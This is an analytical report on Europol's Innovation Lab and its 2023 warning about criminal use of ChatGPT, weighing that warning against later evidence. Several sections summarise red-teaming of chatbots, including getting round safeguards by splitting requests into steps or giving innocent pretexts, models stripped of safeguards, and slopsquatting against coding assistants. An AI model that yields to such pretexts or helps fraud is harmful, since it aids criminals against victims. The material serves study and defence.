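# The Europol Innovation Lab and the criminal misuse of large language models

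## What is the Europol Innovation Lab?

The Europol Innovation Lab is the technology unit of Europol, the European Union's law enforcement agency in The Hague. It follows new technologies that criminals or police might use, and it helps police forces develop and share software. In March 2023 the Lab published a short paper on how criminals could use ChatGPT, one of the first official warnings on the subject.

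Europol supports national police forces, but its own staff cannot arrest anyone. They compare the information that forces send them, look for links between cases in different countries and help coordinate operations across borders. Forces send queries through SIENA, a secure messaging system that connects more than 3,500 authorities, and Europol's staff check them against the agency's databases. In one five-day operation against property crime and drug trafficking around the Baltic Sea, Europol received 96 requests for checks and found 249 matches, and police arrested 40 people (Europol, 2025). The agency had a budget of €223.8 million for 2025 and a workforce of more than 1,700, including the liaison officers whom other countries post there.

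Much of the Lab's writing about crime concerns AI that produces text, pictures or sound. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write text and computer code on request. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. Developers use training and filters as safeguards to make these models refuse harmful requests, and getting round the safeguards is called jailbreaking. A deepfake is a picture, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person appears to do or say something they never did.

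### How the Lab began

On 8 October 2019, EU interior ministers met in Luxembourg to discuss new technology and internal security. According to the Council of the EU's *Justice and Home Affairs Council, 7-8 October 2019* (2019), they expressed "overall support" for an innovation lab at Europol that could monitor technological developments and drive innovation, and discussed its possible tasks. Europol's *Assessing technology in law enforcement* (2025), a guide for police forces, describes this as a mandate.

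From the start, the Lab's job was to find police uses for new technologies as well as to warn about criminal ones. According to the account of the ministers' meeting in *New technologies* (2019), the Lab was to look for new ways of intercepting, decrypting and monitoring, and to examine products before they reached the market. The ministers considered 5G networks, drones and 3D printing as well as AI.

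In January 2020 Europol's director moved three posts to the Innovation Lab project, and in November, in an update for national delegations, Europol (2020) estimated that the next phase would need eleven. The first joint project came out of the pandemic, when police forces needed secure video calls and messaging. The Lab brought together a group of member states to collect their requirements and map the systems they already had. It also wrote a position paper on the European Commission's plans for AI and worked with the German federal police to design the European Clearing Board for Innovation, a network in which contacts from each country's police bring their needs and ideas to the Lab. By September 2023, when Europol (2023) reported on the Lab to the agency's management board, it had sixteen members in three offices: one for projects, one for policy and networks, and one, the Observatory,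 for following technology.

For its first years the Lab rested on the ministers' support and Europol's general powers. Regulation (EU) 2022/991, which amended the regulation governing Europol and took effect in the summer of 2022, gave research and innovation a legal basis of their own. Three articles matter here:

- Under Article 4a, Europol has to follow research that bears on its work, support the member states' research and carry out projects itself, including projects to develop, train and test algorithms for police use.
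- Article 18 allows Europol to process personal data for such projects.
- Article 33a confines that processing to a separate, isolated computing environment, now in use as the Lab's data "sandbox".

The European Commission has said that the 2022 regulation balances Europol's new powers over personal data with people's privacy. The rules may soon change again, since the European Commission (2026) has proposed a new Europol Regulation.

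### The Lab and the Innovation Hub

The Lab is easy to confuse with the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security, which is also housed at Europol's headquarters, because both go back to the same ministers' meeting. Statewatch (2020), a civil liberties organisation, reported that the idea of a hub came from the EU's Counter-Terrorism Coordinator. The ministers had referred to an "Innovation Lab at Europol", but in February 2020 the member state then chairing the Council renamed the initiative. According to a footnote in the Council of the EU's *EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security* (2020), the new name was meant to distinguish the joint venture from the innovation labs that some agencies already had.

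The Lab belongs to Europol and works for police forces. The Hub is a network of agencies and national bodies whose work includes border management, criminal justice and the security side of migration and customs. Its members include Frontex, the EU's border agency, and Eurojust, which links prosecutors. The Fundamental Rights Agency takes part so that rights are considered while a product is still in development. A steering group co-chaired by the member states and the Commission directs the Hub, which has no power over its members' own labs.

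The Hub depends heavily on the Lab. In 2023 Europol called the Hub "still virtual" and noted that the Lab supplied most of its resources. Only one other agency had committed a full-time member of staff: eu-LISA, which runs the EU's large databases. According to the programme that Europol (2025) adopted for 2026 to 2028, the Lab still acts as the Hub's secretariat and leads its team. The Hub's products are joint work. The announcement *Equilibrium between security and privacy* lists Europol, Eurojust, eu-LISA, the Counter-Terrorism Coordinator and two Commission departments as contributors to the Hub's first report on encryption.

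### What the Lab does

The Observatory scans for new technologies, runs workshops in which police officers think through possible futures, and holds expert meetings called the TechWatch Forum. Its December 2025 report on drones and robots is a typical example of its work. According to Riehle's (2026) summary, *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*, the Lab identified 2022 as a turning point, when organised crime began to use unmanned machines in the air, on the ground and under water. The Lab expected this to lead to a new form of "crime-at-a-distance" and judged that police could so far do little to counter such machines at scale. The report combines an observation about the recent past, a forecast and a call for investment, which readers need to distinguish.

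The Observatory publishes its findings in two main series. A Tech Watch Flash is a short paper on a single recent development, while an Observatory report is longer, takes more time to produce, and covers a whole field. The first titles on AI were two Observatory reports from 2022, *Facing Reality? Law Enforcement and the Challenge of Deepfakes* and *Policing in the Metaverse*. *ChatGPT: The Impact of Large Language Models on Law Enforcement* followed as a Tech Watch Flash in March 2023, with a second version for police only. *AI and Policing*, on police use of the technology, came out in 2024, and a practical guide to bias in AI systems in 2025. The most recent title, from September 2026, is the Joint Research Centre's *How emerging privacy technologies could reshape law enforcement*, which presents an assessment of technologies such as AI and encrypted computing that the Centre, the Commission's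 science service, made with Europol.

The Lab's most practical service is the Europol Tool Repository, a website where only police in the EU and the Schengen countries can download software, free of charge. A tool may come from one country's police, a group of countries working together, or an EU-funded research project. Under the process that Europol laid out in 2023, the Lab selects promising ideas and has prototypes built and tested, with legal and security checks at each stage. A tool that passes can go into the repository. Forces then download it directly, as a Lab member explained in *Role of Justice and Home Affairs Agencies* (Zuri, 2025). The Lab also offers small grants to groups of countries that build tools together. In 2023 it had €125,000 for these grants, with a limit of €60,000 per application, and each project had to meet the needs of at least two member states.

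In September 2023 the repository held 24 tools and had more than 1,500 users, who had made over 1,000 downloads. By mid-2025 it held 42 tools, and Europol set a target of 45 for 2026. In the only example of a result that Europol has published, police in a member state used software from the repository to find the house where traffickers were holding their victims. They arrested several suspects and freed several people. Europol named neither the country nor the tool, so nobody outside can judge how much the software contributed. Download counts don't show how much the tools are used either, since an officer may download a program and never open it. The number of times member states asked for support with these tools in an operation is a better indicator. That figure stood at 12 in mid-2025, against a target of 20 for 2026, which suggests the service is useful on a modest scale, although the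 count may miss forces that use the tools without asking for support.

The third line of work is research projects, in which Europol's role has changed. In 2019 it won a place in three projects under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time. GRACE used machine learning to identify, refer and assess images of child sexual exploitation. According to Statewatch, AIDA was to build a data analysis platform against cybercrime and terrorism, and INFINITY was to combine virtual reality with AI for investigators. A fourth project, STARLIGHT, on AI for police forces, followed in 2020. Europol was a full partner in all four. It received €3 million from the grants, including about €2.5 million for staff. In return, it recruited technical specialists to do its share of the development, while the Lab coordinated the work.

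Slow hiring left AIDA and INFINITY short of staff. The small team delivered everything it owed, but Europol gained less technology from the two projects than it had hoped and had to pay back unspent staff money. The 2022 regulation gave the Lab its research mandate but also barred Europol from profiting financially from EU research projects, which took away the grants that had paid for the Lab's technical specialists. Europol warned its management board in 2023 that the specialists still on grant money would leave when STARLIGHT ended in 2025.

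Europol now suggests research topics to the Commission and supplies staff to judge whether proposals meet a real police need. Once a project has its grant, the Lab can put the researchers in touch with officers who know the subject and distribute the finished tools through the repository. Zuri told prospective applicants that, to avoid conflicts of interest, Europol gives no feedback on proposals before submission and joins no consortium, even as a member of an advisory board. For commercial products, the Lab has a separate yearly event in The Hague where companies and researchers show their work to police. The main themes in February 2025 included AI-based analysis and deepfake detection, according to ENACT (2026), an EU-funded network on crime and terrorism.

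### What Europol said about AI and crime before ChatGPT

Europol was concerned about AI before the Lab published anything. In its innovation strategy of October 2019, Europol (2019) wrote that deepfakes and similar means of manipulating data were already having "a direct impact on law enforcement operations". It worried that police might analyse cases wrongly if they could no longer trust recordings. A year later, in its update on the Lab, Europol described criminals as quick to adopt new technology, including AI. Neither document supports these claims with a case.

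The first full treatment of the subject was *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2020. Europol's European Cybercrime Centre, a different department from the Lab, wrote it with the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI and the security company Trend Micro. The partners drew on published research, material from criminal forums and the views of experts at a workshop. They separated present uses from future ones, which makes the report easier to check than most of its kind. The present uses included software for guessing passwords and for solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, along with fake accounts that imitate human behaviour. The partners treated malicious software containing AI as something limited to laboratory demonstrations. Their main forecast was that criminals would both use AI in attacks and attack the AI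 systems of others. They also presented large-scale deception as a future possibility, with AI producing convincing messages to many victims at once.

*Facing Reality?*, the deepfakes report of April 2022, was the first Observatory report. The Lab drew on published research, consultation with experts and its own foresight exercises with police officers. It forecast that deepfakes could become a standard tool of organised crime, and it singled out fraud by people posing as company directors, falsified evidence and non-consensual pornography. Pornographic deepfakes were already widespread, and in 2019 fraudsters had imitated an executive's voice to extract about €220,000 from a British energy company. Falsified evidence, the danger closest to police work, was still largely a future risk. The Lab also repeated an estimate by outside experts that as much as 90 per cent of online content might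 be synthetic by 2026. Newspapers and conference speakers quoted that figure for years, often as Europol's own finding, though it was not based on any measurement.

*Policing in the Metaverse*, which the Lab published in October 2022, went furthest beyond observed crime into possible crime. "Metaverse" was then a fashionable name for shared virtual worlds that people would enter with headsets to work, shop and meet. The Lab again worked from published sources and talks with experts, and it had held a TechWatch Forum on the subject. It expected familiar offences to move into these worlds, including identity theft, money laundering, harassment, child abuse and terrorist recruitment, and it advised police to gain experience there early. There were already reports of harassment in virtual reality, but most of the crimes in the report depended on large numbers of people moving into virtual worlds,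 which had not yet happened. ChatGPT appeared the following month, and within weeks millions of people were using it.

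## What did Europol say about ChatGPT in 2023?

On 27 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Innovation Lab published its first Tech Watch Flash paper. Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023) argued that chatbots could make many kinds of crime easier for people with little skill or knowledge. Europol staff had tested this, but the public version contains their conclusions and almost nothing of what they saw.

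### How the Lab made the report

The Lab held workshops with Europol staff from operational analysis, organised crime, cybercrime, counterterrorism and information technology. The participants gave ChatGPT tasks that a criminal or an investigator might give it, and observed how it responded. They chose ChatGPT because it was the best-known and most widely used LLM. The Lab hoped the results would also help police understand similar systems. At the time, ChatGPT ran on the GPT-3.5 model.

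Shortly before the report came out, OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying users and said that it was less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content. The Lab retested the criminal uses it had found and reported that all of them still worked, in some cases with more advanced answers. OpenAI's claim could still be true, because a model can refuse far more often than its predecessor and still eventually produce an answer for every task, and Europol did not publish how often either model refused.

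Europol also didn't publish the number of workshops, participants, tasks or attempts. It published no transcripts, and no comparison with what the same people could have found through a search engine. Europol had a good reason to withhold some of this, since a request that gets a harmful answer out of a chatbot is useful to criminals, but that reason doesn't apply to a success rate. The missing details may be in the longer version that Europol produced for law enforcement only, but outsiders can't check.

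In May 2023, the member state chairing the Council of the European Union summarised the workshops' findings for the others in the Council's *Artificial intelligence from a law enforcement perspective* (2023). The summary mentions the online grooming of children, which does not appear in the public version, and police uses that the public version barely touches, such as open-source research, intelligence analysis and the development of investigative tools. The chair had probably seen the longer version or heard a briefing on it, so the summary gives some idea of what else the workshops covered.

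The sources that Europol did publish are weak evidence of crime. Most of the report's eighteen footnotes cite technology companies, news articles or security firms' websites, and none cites a police case. Europol used ChatGPT to write the report's glossary of AI terms, and warned on the next page that ChatGPT's answers are often wrong.

### Faster learning, and the problem of uplift

The report's broadest claim is that ChatGPT helps criminals learn. Someone who knows nothing about a type of crime could ask for the key information and then explore it with further questions. The Lab's examples included breaking into a home, terrorism, cybercrime and child sexual abuse. The Lab found that users could often get round the safeguards, so it did not think refusals would stop them.

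Europol conceded that all the information ChatGPT provides is "freely available on the internet". Its argument therefore depends on ChatGPT making that information faster and easier to use. A person using a search engine has to find the relevant pages, read them and combine the information, while a chatbot does this for them and adapts its answer to their situation. The Lab called this "explorative communication" and considered it one of the technology's greatest impacts.

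Europol showed that ChatGPT would give harmful answers, but it published nothing about how people would have fared without them. That comparison is needed to measure uplift, the usual word for how much more a criminal can do with a model than with search engines and other existing tools. Researchers can measure uplift by giving the same task to two similar groups, one with only a search engine and the other with a model as well, and comparing how many people succeed and how long they take. If 30 out of 100 people succeed with only the search engine and 33 out of 100 succeed with the model as well, the uplift is small, even if the model's answers look alarming.

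How much a quicker answer helps also depends on the crime. Reading instructions is a small part of a burglary, because the burglar still has to get into the house. Email fraud depends heavily on the text, so a machine that writes well could make a bigger difference.

ChatGPT's mistakes also reduce how much it helps criminals. Europol warned that ChatGPT's answers sound plausible but are often inaccurate, and it advised police officers to learn to judge them. It did not apply this warning to criminals, although a beginner is least likely to notice an error. The report therefore shows that ChatGPT could help criminals learn in early 2023, but not how useful that help was.

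### Phishing and propaganda

Europol's case was stronger on phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into revealing passwords, opening harmful files or paying money. Spelling and grammar mistakes had often given such messages away. The Lab argued that with ChatGPT, someone with only basic English could convincingly impersonate an organisation or a person and adapt the message to the fraud, such as a false investment offer or "CEO fraud", in which the sender poses as the head of a company to order a payment. A model could also imitate a particular person's writing style, reply in context when the victim answers, and produce fake social media activity to make an investment look popular.

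This claim doesn't depend on secret information or the user's technical skill, and anyone with an account could see that ChatGPT wrote fluent emails. The Lab expected criminals to produce these messages faster, more convincingly and in much greater numbers, but it had no figures on how many more people would fall for them.

The Lab also argued that a user could, with little effort, produce large amounts of propaganda and disinformation in support of a chosen narrative. It added that some readers might trust such text more because a machine seems objective. Its examples on terrorism were more modest, such as ChatGPT helping someone gather information on terrorist financing or anonymous file sharing. These examples again raise the question of uplift.

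Language models could already write credible news before ChatGPT. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Mozes, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which Kreps and colleagues used three versions of GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model, to write 20 stories about the seizure of a North Korean ship. Most readers found the stories credible. Only the smallest version did measurably worse than a *New York Times* article, although the researchers had picked the best stories by hand. ChatGPT's main contribution was therefore to give this ability to people who would never have set up a language model themselves. That supports Europol's point about effort but gives little indication of how many minds the text would change.

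### The claim about malware

Europol's fourth claim was that people who could not program could already use ChatGPT to produce basic malicious tools, such as phishing pages and harmful scripts for Office documents. More skilled criminals could use it to refine or automate their methods. GPT-4 was even better at understanding code and correcting mistakes.

Besides warning about what criminals might do, Europol stated that "malicious actors" had quickly exploited ChatGPT to create malware. In the next sentence it cited a blog post from the security company Check Point, but that post describes work by Check Point's own researchers. In *OpwnAI*, Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen (2022) set out to build a complete attack in which AI wrote all the code. They had ChatGPT write a phishing email and a malicious script for an attached Excel file. For the program that would give an attacker control of the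 victim's computer, they used Codex, a separate OpenAI system for writing code.

The post describes a demonstration by professional researchers. They knew which parts an attack needs, repeated their requests until the results were good enough, and assembled the pieces themselves, so they did not test whether a beginner could do the same. They also noted that simple precautions would stop the attack. Europol credited the whole attack chain to ChatGPT, but the feature that let the attacker give commands in plain English relied on Codex.

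Better evidence was available. In Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), a follow-up from 6 January that Europol did not cite, the company reported what it had found on criminal forums:

- On 21 December 2022, a user called USDoD posted a program for encrypting files and said it was the first he had ever written. He confirmed that OpenAI's software had helped. Check Point thought that someone could turn it into ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, if they first fixed its errors.
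- On 29 December, another user shared a simple program for stealing documents, which he had made with ChatGPT. He already had technical skills and seemed to want to teach less capable criminals.
- On New Year's Eve, a third user showed how ChatGPT could help build an illegal online marketplace. The code he posted looked up the current prices of cryptocurrencies.

These posts support a narrower version of Europol's claim. Within about a month of ChatGPT's release, people on criminal forums were using it to write tools, and at least one had little programming experience. However, USDoD was already an established criminal who sold stolen databases, so ChatGPT widened what he could do but didn't bring a new person into crime. Check Point described the tools as basic and identified no victims. It also said it was too early to tell whether ChatGPT would become a favourite among criminals.

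### What Europol predicted and recommended

The 2023 report mixes present uses with future ones, which Europol's European Cybercrime Centre and its partners had kept apart in their 2020 report on AI. Four of its forecasts are specific enough to check:

- Newer models would write messages and propaganda that are harder to distinguish from human work, and would produce better code. Europol treated this as certain.
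- Developers could combine chatbots with systems that generate pictures, sound and video, which would link them to deepfakes.
- Dark LLMs, which the Lab described as chatbots without safeguards or models trained on harmful material, "may become a key criminal business model".
- It would become "easier than ever" to commit crimes without any prior knowledge.

Europol attached no dates or quantities to any of these forecasts. The forecasts of better output and links with deepfakes are fairly easy to check, because anyone can examine the products. Dark LLMs would count as a business only if criminals regularly paid for them, which advertisements alone would not prove. The forecast about skill is the hardest to confirm, because it needs evidence that people are using a model to commit crimes they could not have managed before. A general rise in fraud or hacking would not show this.

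The report ends with five recommendations. Europol wanted greater awareness of the risks so that people would find and close loopholes quickly. It advised police forces to study the effects on every type of crime, including those with no obvious link to computers, and to train officers to use LLMs and judge their answers for accuracy and bias. It called for contact with the technology industry to keep improving safety mechanisms. It also suggested that forces explore models trained on their own specialised data, provided that they protect fundamental rights, keep sensitive information confidential and check for bias first.

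Most of this advice is about preparing the police. Europol set no standard that a chatbot should meet before release, but it argued that police and child-protection organisations should help companies design safeguards. It also asked whether anyone should tell the police about users who generate harmful content, but did not answer. The suggestion about police models shows that the Lab was promoting the technology as well as warning about it, which had been its double task since 2019.

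### How others received the report

News coverage was wide and mostly followed Europol's press release, which Euro Security's *The criminal use of ChatGPT* (2023) reproduces. The release changed the report's emphasis. The report used the phrase "grim outlook" for malicious code and its "active exploitation" by criminals, while the release used it for LLMs in general and their "potential exploitation". The release also left out the report's concession that ChatGPT's information was already online.

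Journalists picked up the phrase "grim outlook", which appears in full in the headline of Our Today's *Europol sounds alarm about criminal use of ChatGPT, sees grim outlook* (2023), a Reuters story. SecurityWeek's *‘Grim’ Criminal Abuse of ChatGPT is Coming, Europol Warns*, from the news agency AFP, has only the word "grim" in its headline. AFP correctly described Check Point's work as a study of what the chatbot could do. TechRadar's headline, *Europol warns ChatGPT is being used to commit crime*, presented criminal use as a fact. That was a fair reading of Europol's sentence about malware, but stronger than the evidence behind it. Some outlets did report the concession, including a trade magazine, in Security Management's *Europol Research Shares How ChatGPT Might Be Used to Facilitate, Fight Crime*.

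One of Europol's stated aims was to open a dialogue with AI companies about safeguards. OpenAI does not seem to have answered the report in public, and neither the Reuters nor the AFP story contains a comment from the company. The closest thing to a reply is a general remark by its chief executive, Sam Altman, in an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, which Security Management quoted. Altman argued that releasing the technology gradually gives institutions and regulators time to react, and lets society discover misuses that the company's testers would never imagine. On that view, Europol's workshops were the kind of reaction OpenAI had hoped for. Gradual release also exposes the public to flaws before the company has fixed them.

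On 4 May, Europol sent the report to the national delegations in the Council of the European Union. A Council note summarised the findings four days later, and in it the chair asked the delegations whether they saw a need for a common strategy against the criminal abuse of general-purpose AI. The summary described the abuse as "potential", but it too omitted the point that the information was already online. In September, Europol told its management board that this report and the Observatory's other recent ones had led to practical follow-up, such as contributions to two internal analyses, workshops for operational staff and advice to specialists. It did not mention any company changing a safeguard as a result.

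Outside the EU institutions, people mainly cited the report as an authority. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "sobering" the next day, and in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* he cited it as a sign that AI already posed serious risks, long before any machine matched human intelligence. He and Reuel then used it in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* to argue for global regulation. They wrote that Europol had warned that cybercrime might increase greatly, though Europol had not estimated the size of any increase. Mozes and colleagues cited the report in the introduction to their survey of research on criminal uses of LLMs, describing it as a response to growing concern and repeating its three main areas: fraud, disinformation and cybercrime.

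There is little published criticism of Europol's warnings. The clearest reservation in the press came in Computer Weekly's *Europol warns cops to prep for malicious AI abuse*, which noted that security specialists saw AI-written malware as a longer-term danger. The same article quoted Julia O'Toole, the head of a company that sells security products, strongly supporting the warning about phishing. Mozes and colleagues suggested more broadly, without directing the point at Europol, that people may worry about the safety of LLMs more because of what they expect from future versions than because of anything they have observed. They also found that 43 of the 93 papers they discussed had not been peer reviewed.

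The best defence of the Lab is that police cannot wait for court cases before they prepare, so a warning has to come early to be useful. The Lab called its report "a first exploration" and asked specialists to take the research further. It also admitted that much of ChatGPT's code was still basic, which was close to the view that Computer Weekly reported. This is a reasonable defence of the forecasts, but it does not excuse the sentence about malware, which described events that had supposedly already happened and for which Check Point's forum posts had been public for almost three months.

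## Have criminals used language models as Europol predicted?

Criminals have used language models in several of the ways that Europol described in March 2023, and the evidence is best for fraud. Nobody has shown how much crime the models have added. Four kinds of evidence bear on the question, and they support different claims:

- A test shows that a model can do something, such as write a convincing phishing email.
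- An offer on a criminal forum shows that someone hopes to sell a tool.
- An investigated case shows that criminals used it.
- A measurement shows how common the use is, or how much harm it adds.

The 2023 report relied mainly on tests. Europol's later evidence comes largely from its Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA), a regular report on cybercrime. The latest edition, *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), draws mainly on qualitative information from major investigations that the agency supported in 2025. Europol's analysts warned that the previous edition, *Steal, deal and repeat* (2025), covered only the parts of the trade in stolen data that the agency's cybercrime centre could see.

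Reports of this kind can show that a practice exists, but not what share of fraud involves AI, because the cases are not a random sample. A lone fraudster using an ordinary chatbot, for example, may never appear among them. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) add in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* that incident reports rarely specify which model the criminals used.

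### Fraud

Phishing was already growing for reasons unrelated to language models. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2023* explained that EU payment rules had made fraud with stolen card details harder, so criminals were concentrating on deceiving people instead. Ready-made phishing kits also let groups with little technical expertise succeed. A rise in phishing since then is therefore weak evidence that criminals have used language models.

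A year later, Europol reported in its *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2024* that services on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software, could help fraudsters write scripts and phishing emails. Fraudsters were also using deepfake voices to impersonate company directors. By 2025, Europol said that language models and other generative AI had made many deceptions more effective, partly by adapting messages to the victim's language and culture.

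The 2025 IOCTA supports its broader claim that AI increases the scale and efficiency of cybercrime by citing Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (SOCTA, 2025), which covers organised crime as a whole. The agreement between the two reports is therefore not independent confirmation.

According to the 2026 IOCTA, fraud operations use AI to write conversation scripts for call centre workers and to help with computer code. They also increasingly use voice bots to screen potential victims, so that human operators can focus on the most promising ones. The 2023 report had concentrated on better messages, but these bots mainly save labour, which could matter more to a large call centre than good grammar.

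Europol did not say how many centres use such bots. Large-scale fraud needs phone numbers and online accounts as well as fluent text, and Europol had much firmer figures for the older equipment that supplies them. In October 2025, police arrested seven Latvians who ran a SIM farm with about 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards. Customers had used it to create more than 49 million online accounts.

The most detailed test of how models could help a fraudster comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates AI. Mai and colleagues studied romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft, with advice from police and policy experts. They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. For each stage they wrote two questions, one in which the questioner admitted the criminal purpose and one in which the questioner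 gave an innocent pretext, such as preparing a presentation on security. They put the questions to fourteen models, in a total of 20,088 evaluations.

Another model graded the answers on two six-point scales, one for whether an answer gave the criminal something to use and the other for whether it went beyond a basic web search. On the first scale, 88.5 per cent of answers were refusals or generic information, and only 5.6 per cent contained material ready for immediate use or anything more advanced. On the second, 67.5 per cent were refusals or no better than a basic search.

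The grader considered the remaining answers, almost a third, at least better organised than the results of manual research. This is close to the advantage Europol had claimed for ChatGPT, quicker access to public information. But the researchers relied on experts' judgement of what a search would find and had nobody carry out the searches, so they did not make the direct comparison that would measure uplift.

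Safeguards made a large difference. Two of the fourteen models were open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with their safeguards removed. They gave ready-to-use material, or better, in 22.5 per cent of answers. When the questions had an innocent pretext, a small altered version of Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 3.26 out of 6 for usable material, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.45. However, an unaltered model from the French company Mistral had the highest average for information.

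These results also qualify Europol's 2023 claim that it was "trivial" to get malicious code out of ChatGPT by breaking a request into steps. All the questions in the British test broke the crime into steps, but the models still refused most questions that stated a criminal purpose. An innocent pretext raised the average score for usable material by 0.86 points, but most answers still had little practical use. Simple jailbreaking instructions had no measurable effect.

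A determined criminal might do better, since Mai and colleagues did not try advanced jailbreaks. They used only text, although much of the reported fraud with AI involves pictures or video. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores may not hold for newer ones.

Experiments on real people come closer to measuring harm. In an endnote to the 2025 IOCTA, Europol cited a 2024 experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues on spear phishing, which uses messages personalised for each recipient. According to Europol, about 12 per cent of recipients clicked a link in a human-written message, while about 54 per cent clicked one in a message written by a language model.

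The significance of the gap depends on what kind of human messages were used in the comparison. Europol called them "likely written by humans" in the main text, which suggests that they were not written by skilled fraudsters for the same recipients. If they were ordinary mass mailings, much of the gap may come from personalisation, which a patient human can also provide. The model's advantage would then be its ability to personalise messages cheaply for thousands of people.

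In a later experiment by Heiding and Lermen, which Mai and colleagues summarise, phishing emails from six models deceived 11 per cent of older volunteers. The two experiments differ too much to compare their rates directly. They show that AI-written phishing works on some people, but they do not measure how many extra victims it has created outside an experiment.

### Dark LLMs

Sellers of dark LLMs appeared soon after Europol's forecast. In 2024, Europol reported that it had detected "unethical" models the previous year and that malicious ones were increasingly on offer on both the ordinary web and the dark web. In 2025, it listed them with phishing kits and password-stealing software among the services criminals could buy on underground platforms.

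According to the 2026 edition, the developer of such a product may remove the filters from a legitimate model or build a new model without them. Europol says criminals can also give a model malware samples, fraud manuals or guides to avoiding detection, to make its answers more useful for a particular crime.

It is less clear whether this has become an important business. Police have closed two forums that offered AI tools, Cracked and Nulled, which had more than four million and five million users respectively. Europol estimated that Cracked had generated about $4 million in revenue and that Nulled took about $1 million a year, but these figures cover all the forums' business. Europol noted in the same report that many sellers of stolen data exaggerate what they have or offer fakes, and sellers of AI tools have the same incentive.

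Better evidence would resemble what police found when they disrupted LabHost, a service that rented out phishing kits, in 2024. It had about 10,000 users and at least 40,000 phishing domains, and a monthly subscription cost around $250. Europol has published nothing comparable about a dark LLM.

There is also reason to doubt that the market will grow very large. In the 2026 IOCTA, Europol cited industry intelligence that fraudsters frequently use jailbroken versions of public models. A criminal who can jailbreak a public chatbot, or download an open-weight model with its safeguards already removed, has little need to pay for a special product. Europol was therefore right that criminals would want models without safeguards, but has not shown that selling them is a major business.

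### Malware, skill and agentic AI

The forecast that models would produce better code is easy to accept, and Europol now reports that criminals use that ability. In 2026 it said that AI tools for assembling code, among other things, help ransomware groups change their methods quickly. Some groups that rent out ransomware were also adding AI features to attract customers.

Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and said attacks were rising steadily. It attributed the growing number of brands to competition between criminals, police action and new technology, but did not isolate the effect of AI. Criminals could also build on leaked code from older groups such as Conti and LockBit.

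The same problem affects the forecast that crime would become "easier than ever" for people with no prior knowledge. Europol wrote in 2024, without giving figures, that the number of cybercriminals was growing steadily, partly because new technologies made it easier to start. But criminals without technical skills could already rent the tools they needed. Phobos, a ransomware service, let customers adapt an attack with minimal expertise. Europol has not published a case in which someone used a language model to commit a crime they could not have committed with such services.

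Agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of steps with little human direction, could change this, because the user would no longer need to understand each step. The 2026 IOCTA is inconsistent about how much criminals already use it. In the fraud chapter, Europol called agentic AI "a developing driver for crime" and expected it to raise the threat. In the closing outlook, it stated that criminals had already begun using systems that can conduct whole criminal operations with little or no human involvement. The two statements could both be true if only a few groups had started, but Europol did not say this or give an example.

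AI companies can see misuse that never reaches the police, because it happens on their own systems. Mai and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, published in August and October 2025, as evidence that people were using AI to get remote jobs under false identities, profile victims and write phishing messages. That year, Anthropic also described what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI.

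That account supports the claim that attackers have used agentic AI, though it concerns spying rather than the fraud that Europol mainly describes. Company reports are also incomplete, because a provider can examine accounts on its own service but can't observe someone running an altered open-weight model on a private computer.

### Attacks on the victim's AI

Europol's 2023 report treated AI as a tool that criminals use. It did not discuss criminals turning victims' own AI tools against them, although in 2020 Europol's cybercrime centre and its partners had forecast attacks on AI systems.

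One version, known as slopsquatting, exploits the mistakes of AI coding assistants, which sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. Europol explained in 2025 that an attacker watches for an invented name that comes up repeatedly, then publishes a malicious package under that name. A programmer who trusts the assistant may install it without checking. Europol did not name a victim. Safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping criminals would not prevent this attack, because the programmer's request is harmless.

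### Child abuse images and propaganda

The clearest criminal case with generative AI involved child sexual abuse material (CSAM) made with image models rather than language models. In Operation Cumberland, police investigated a 28-year-old man who produced AI-generated CSAM and sold monthly subscriptions to customers from 29 countries. Subscribers could also join a closed community of about 1,500 members, who exchanged advice on producing the images and avoiding detection.

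Danish police arrested the man in 2024. Denmark led the investigation, which involved 19 countries and had support from Europol and its Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce. According to Europol, police identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 people worldwide in coordinated action in 2025. The case shows that a group of offenders had organised around the technology and that customers were willing to pay. Europol has shown neither for dark LLMs.

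Offenders mainly make these images by typing a description into a text-to-image model or by using another kind of model to alter an existing photograph. To avoid content filters, they often run models offline and train them on real abuse material. The growing number of images makes it harder for investigators to identify victims, because investigators must also work out whether the child in a picture is real.

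Language models play a different part in grooming. In 2024 Europol reported their use in sexual extortion and suggested that they might let offenders approach children in almost any language. In 2025 it wrote, in the present tense, that offenders can target several victims in different languages at once. It again cited SOCTA but did not describe a case.

Reports of financial sexual extortion to the American child protection centre NCMEC rose by about 70 per cent, from 13,842 in the first half of 2024 to 23,593 in the first half of 2025. Europol did not say how many involved AI, so the increase cannot show what language models contributed.

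Propaganda is harder to assess from the IOCTA, which is about cybercrime. In 2026, when Europol discussed interference by groups linked to foreign states, it listed attacks that overload websites, intrusions, data theft and ransomware, but not machine-written text. The omission is only weak evidence against the 2023 forecast, since most propaganda would fall outside the report's subject.

The table compares the main forecasts of 2023 with this evidence.

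| Forecast in 2023 | Best evidence since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More convincing fraud messages | Experiments on real people; Europol reports criminal use | Confirmed, but the number of extra victims is unknown |
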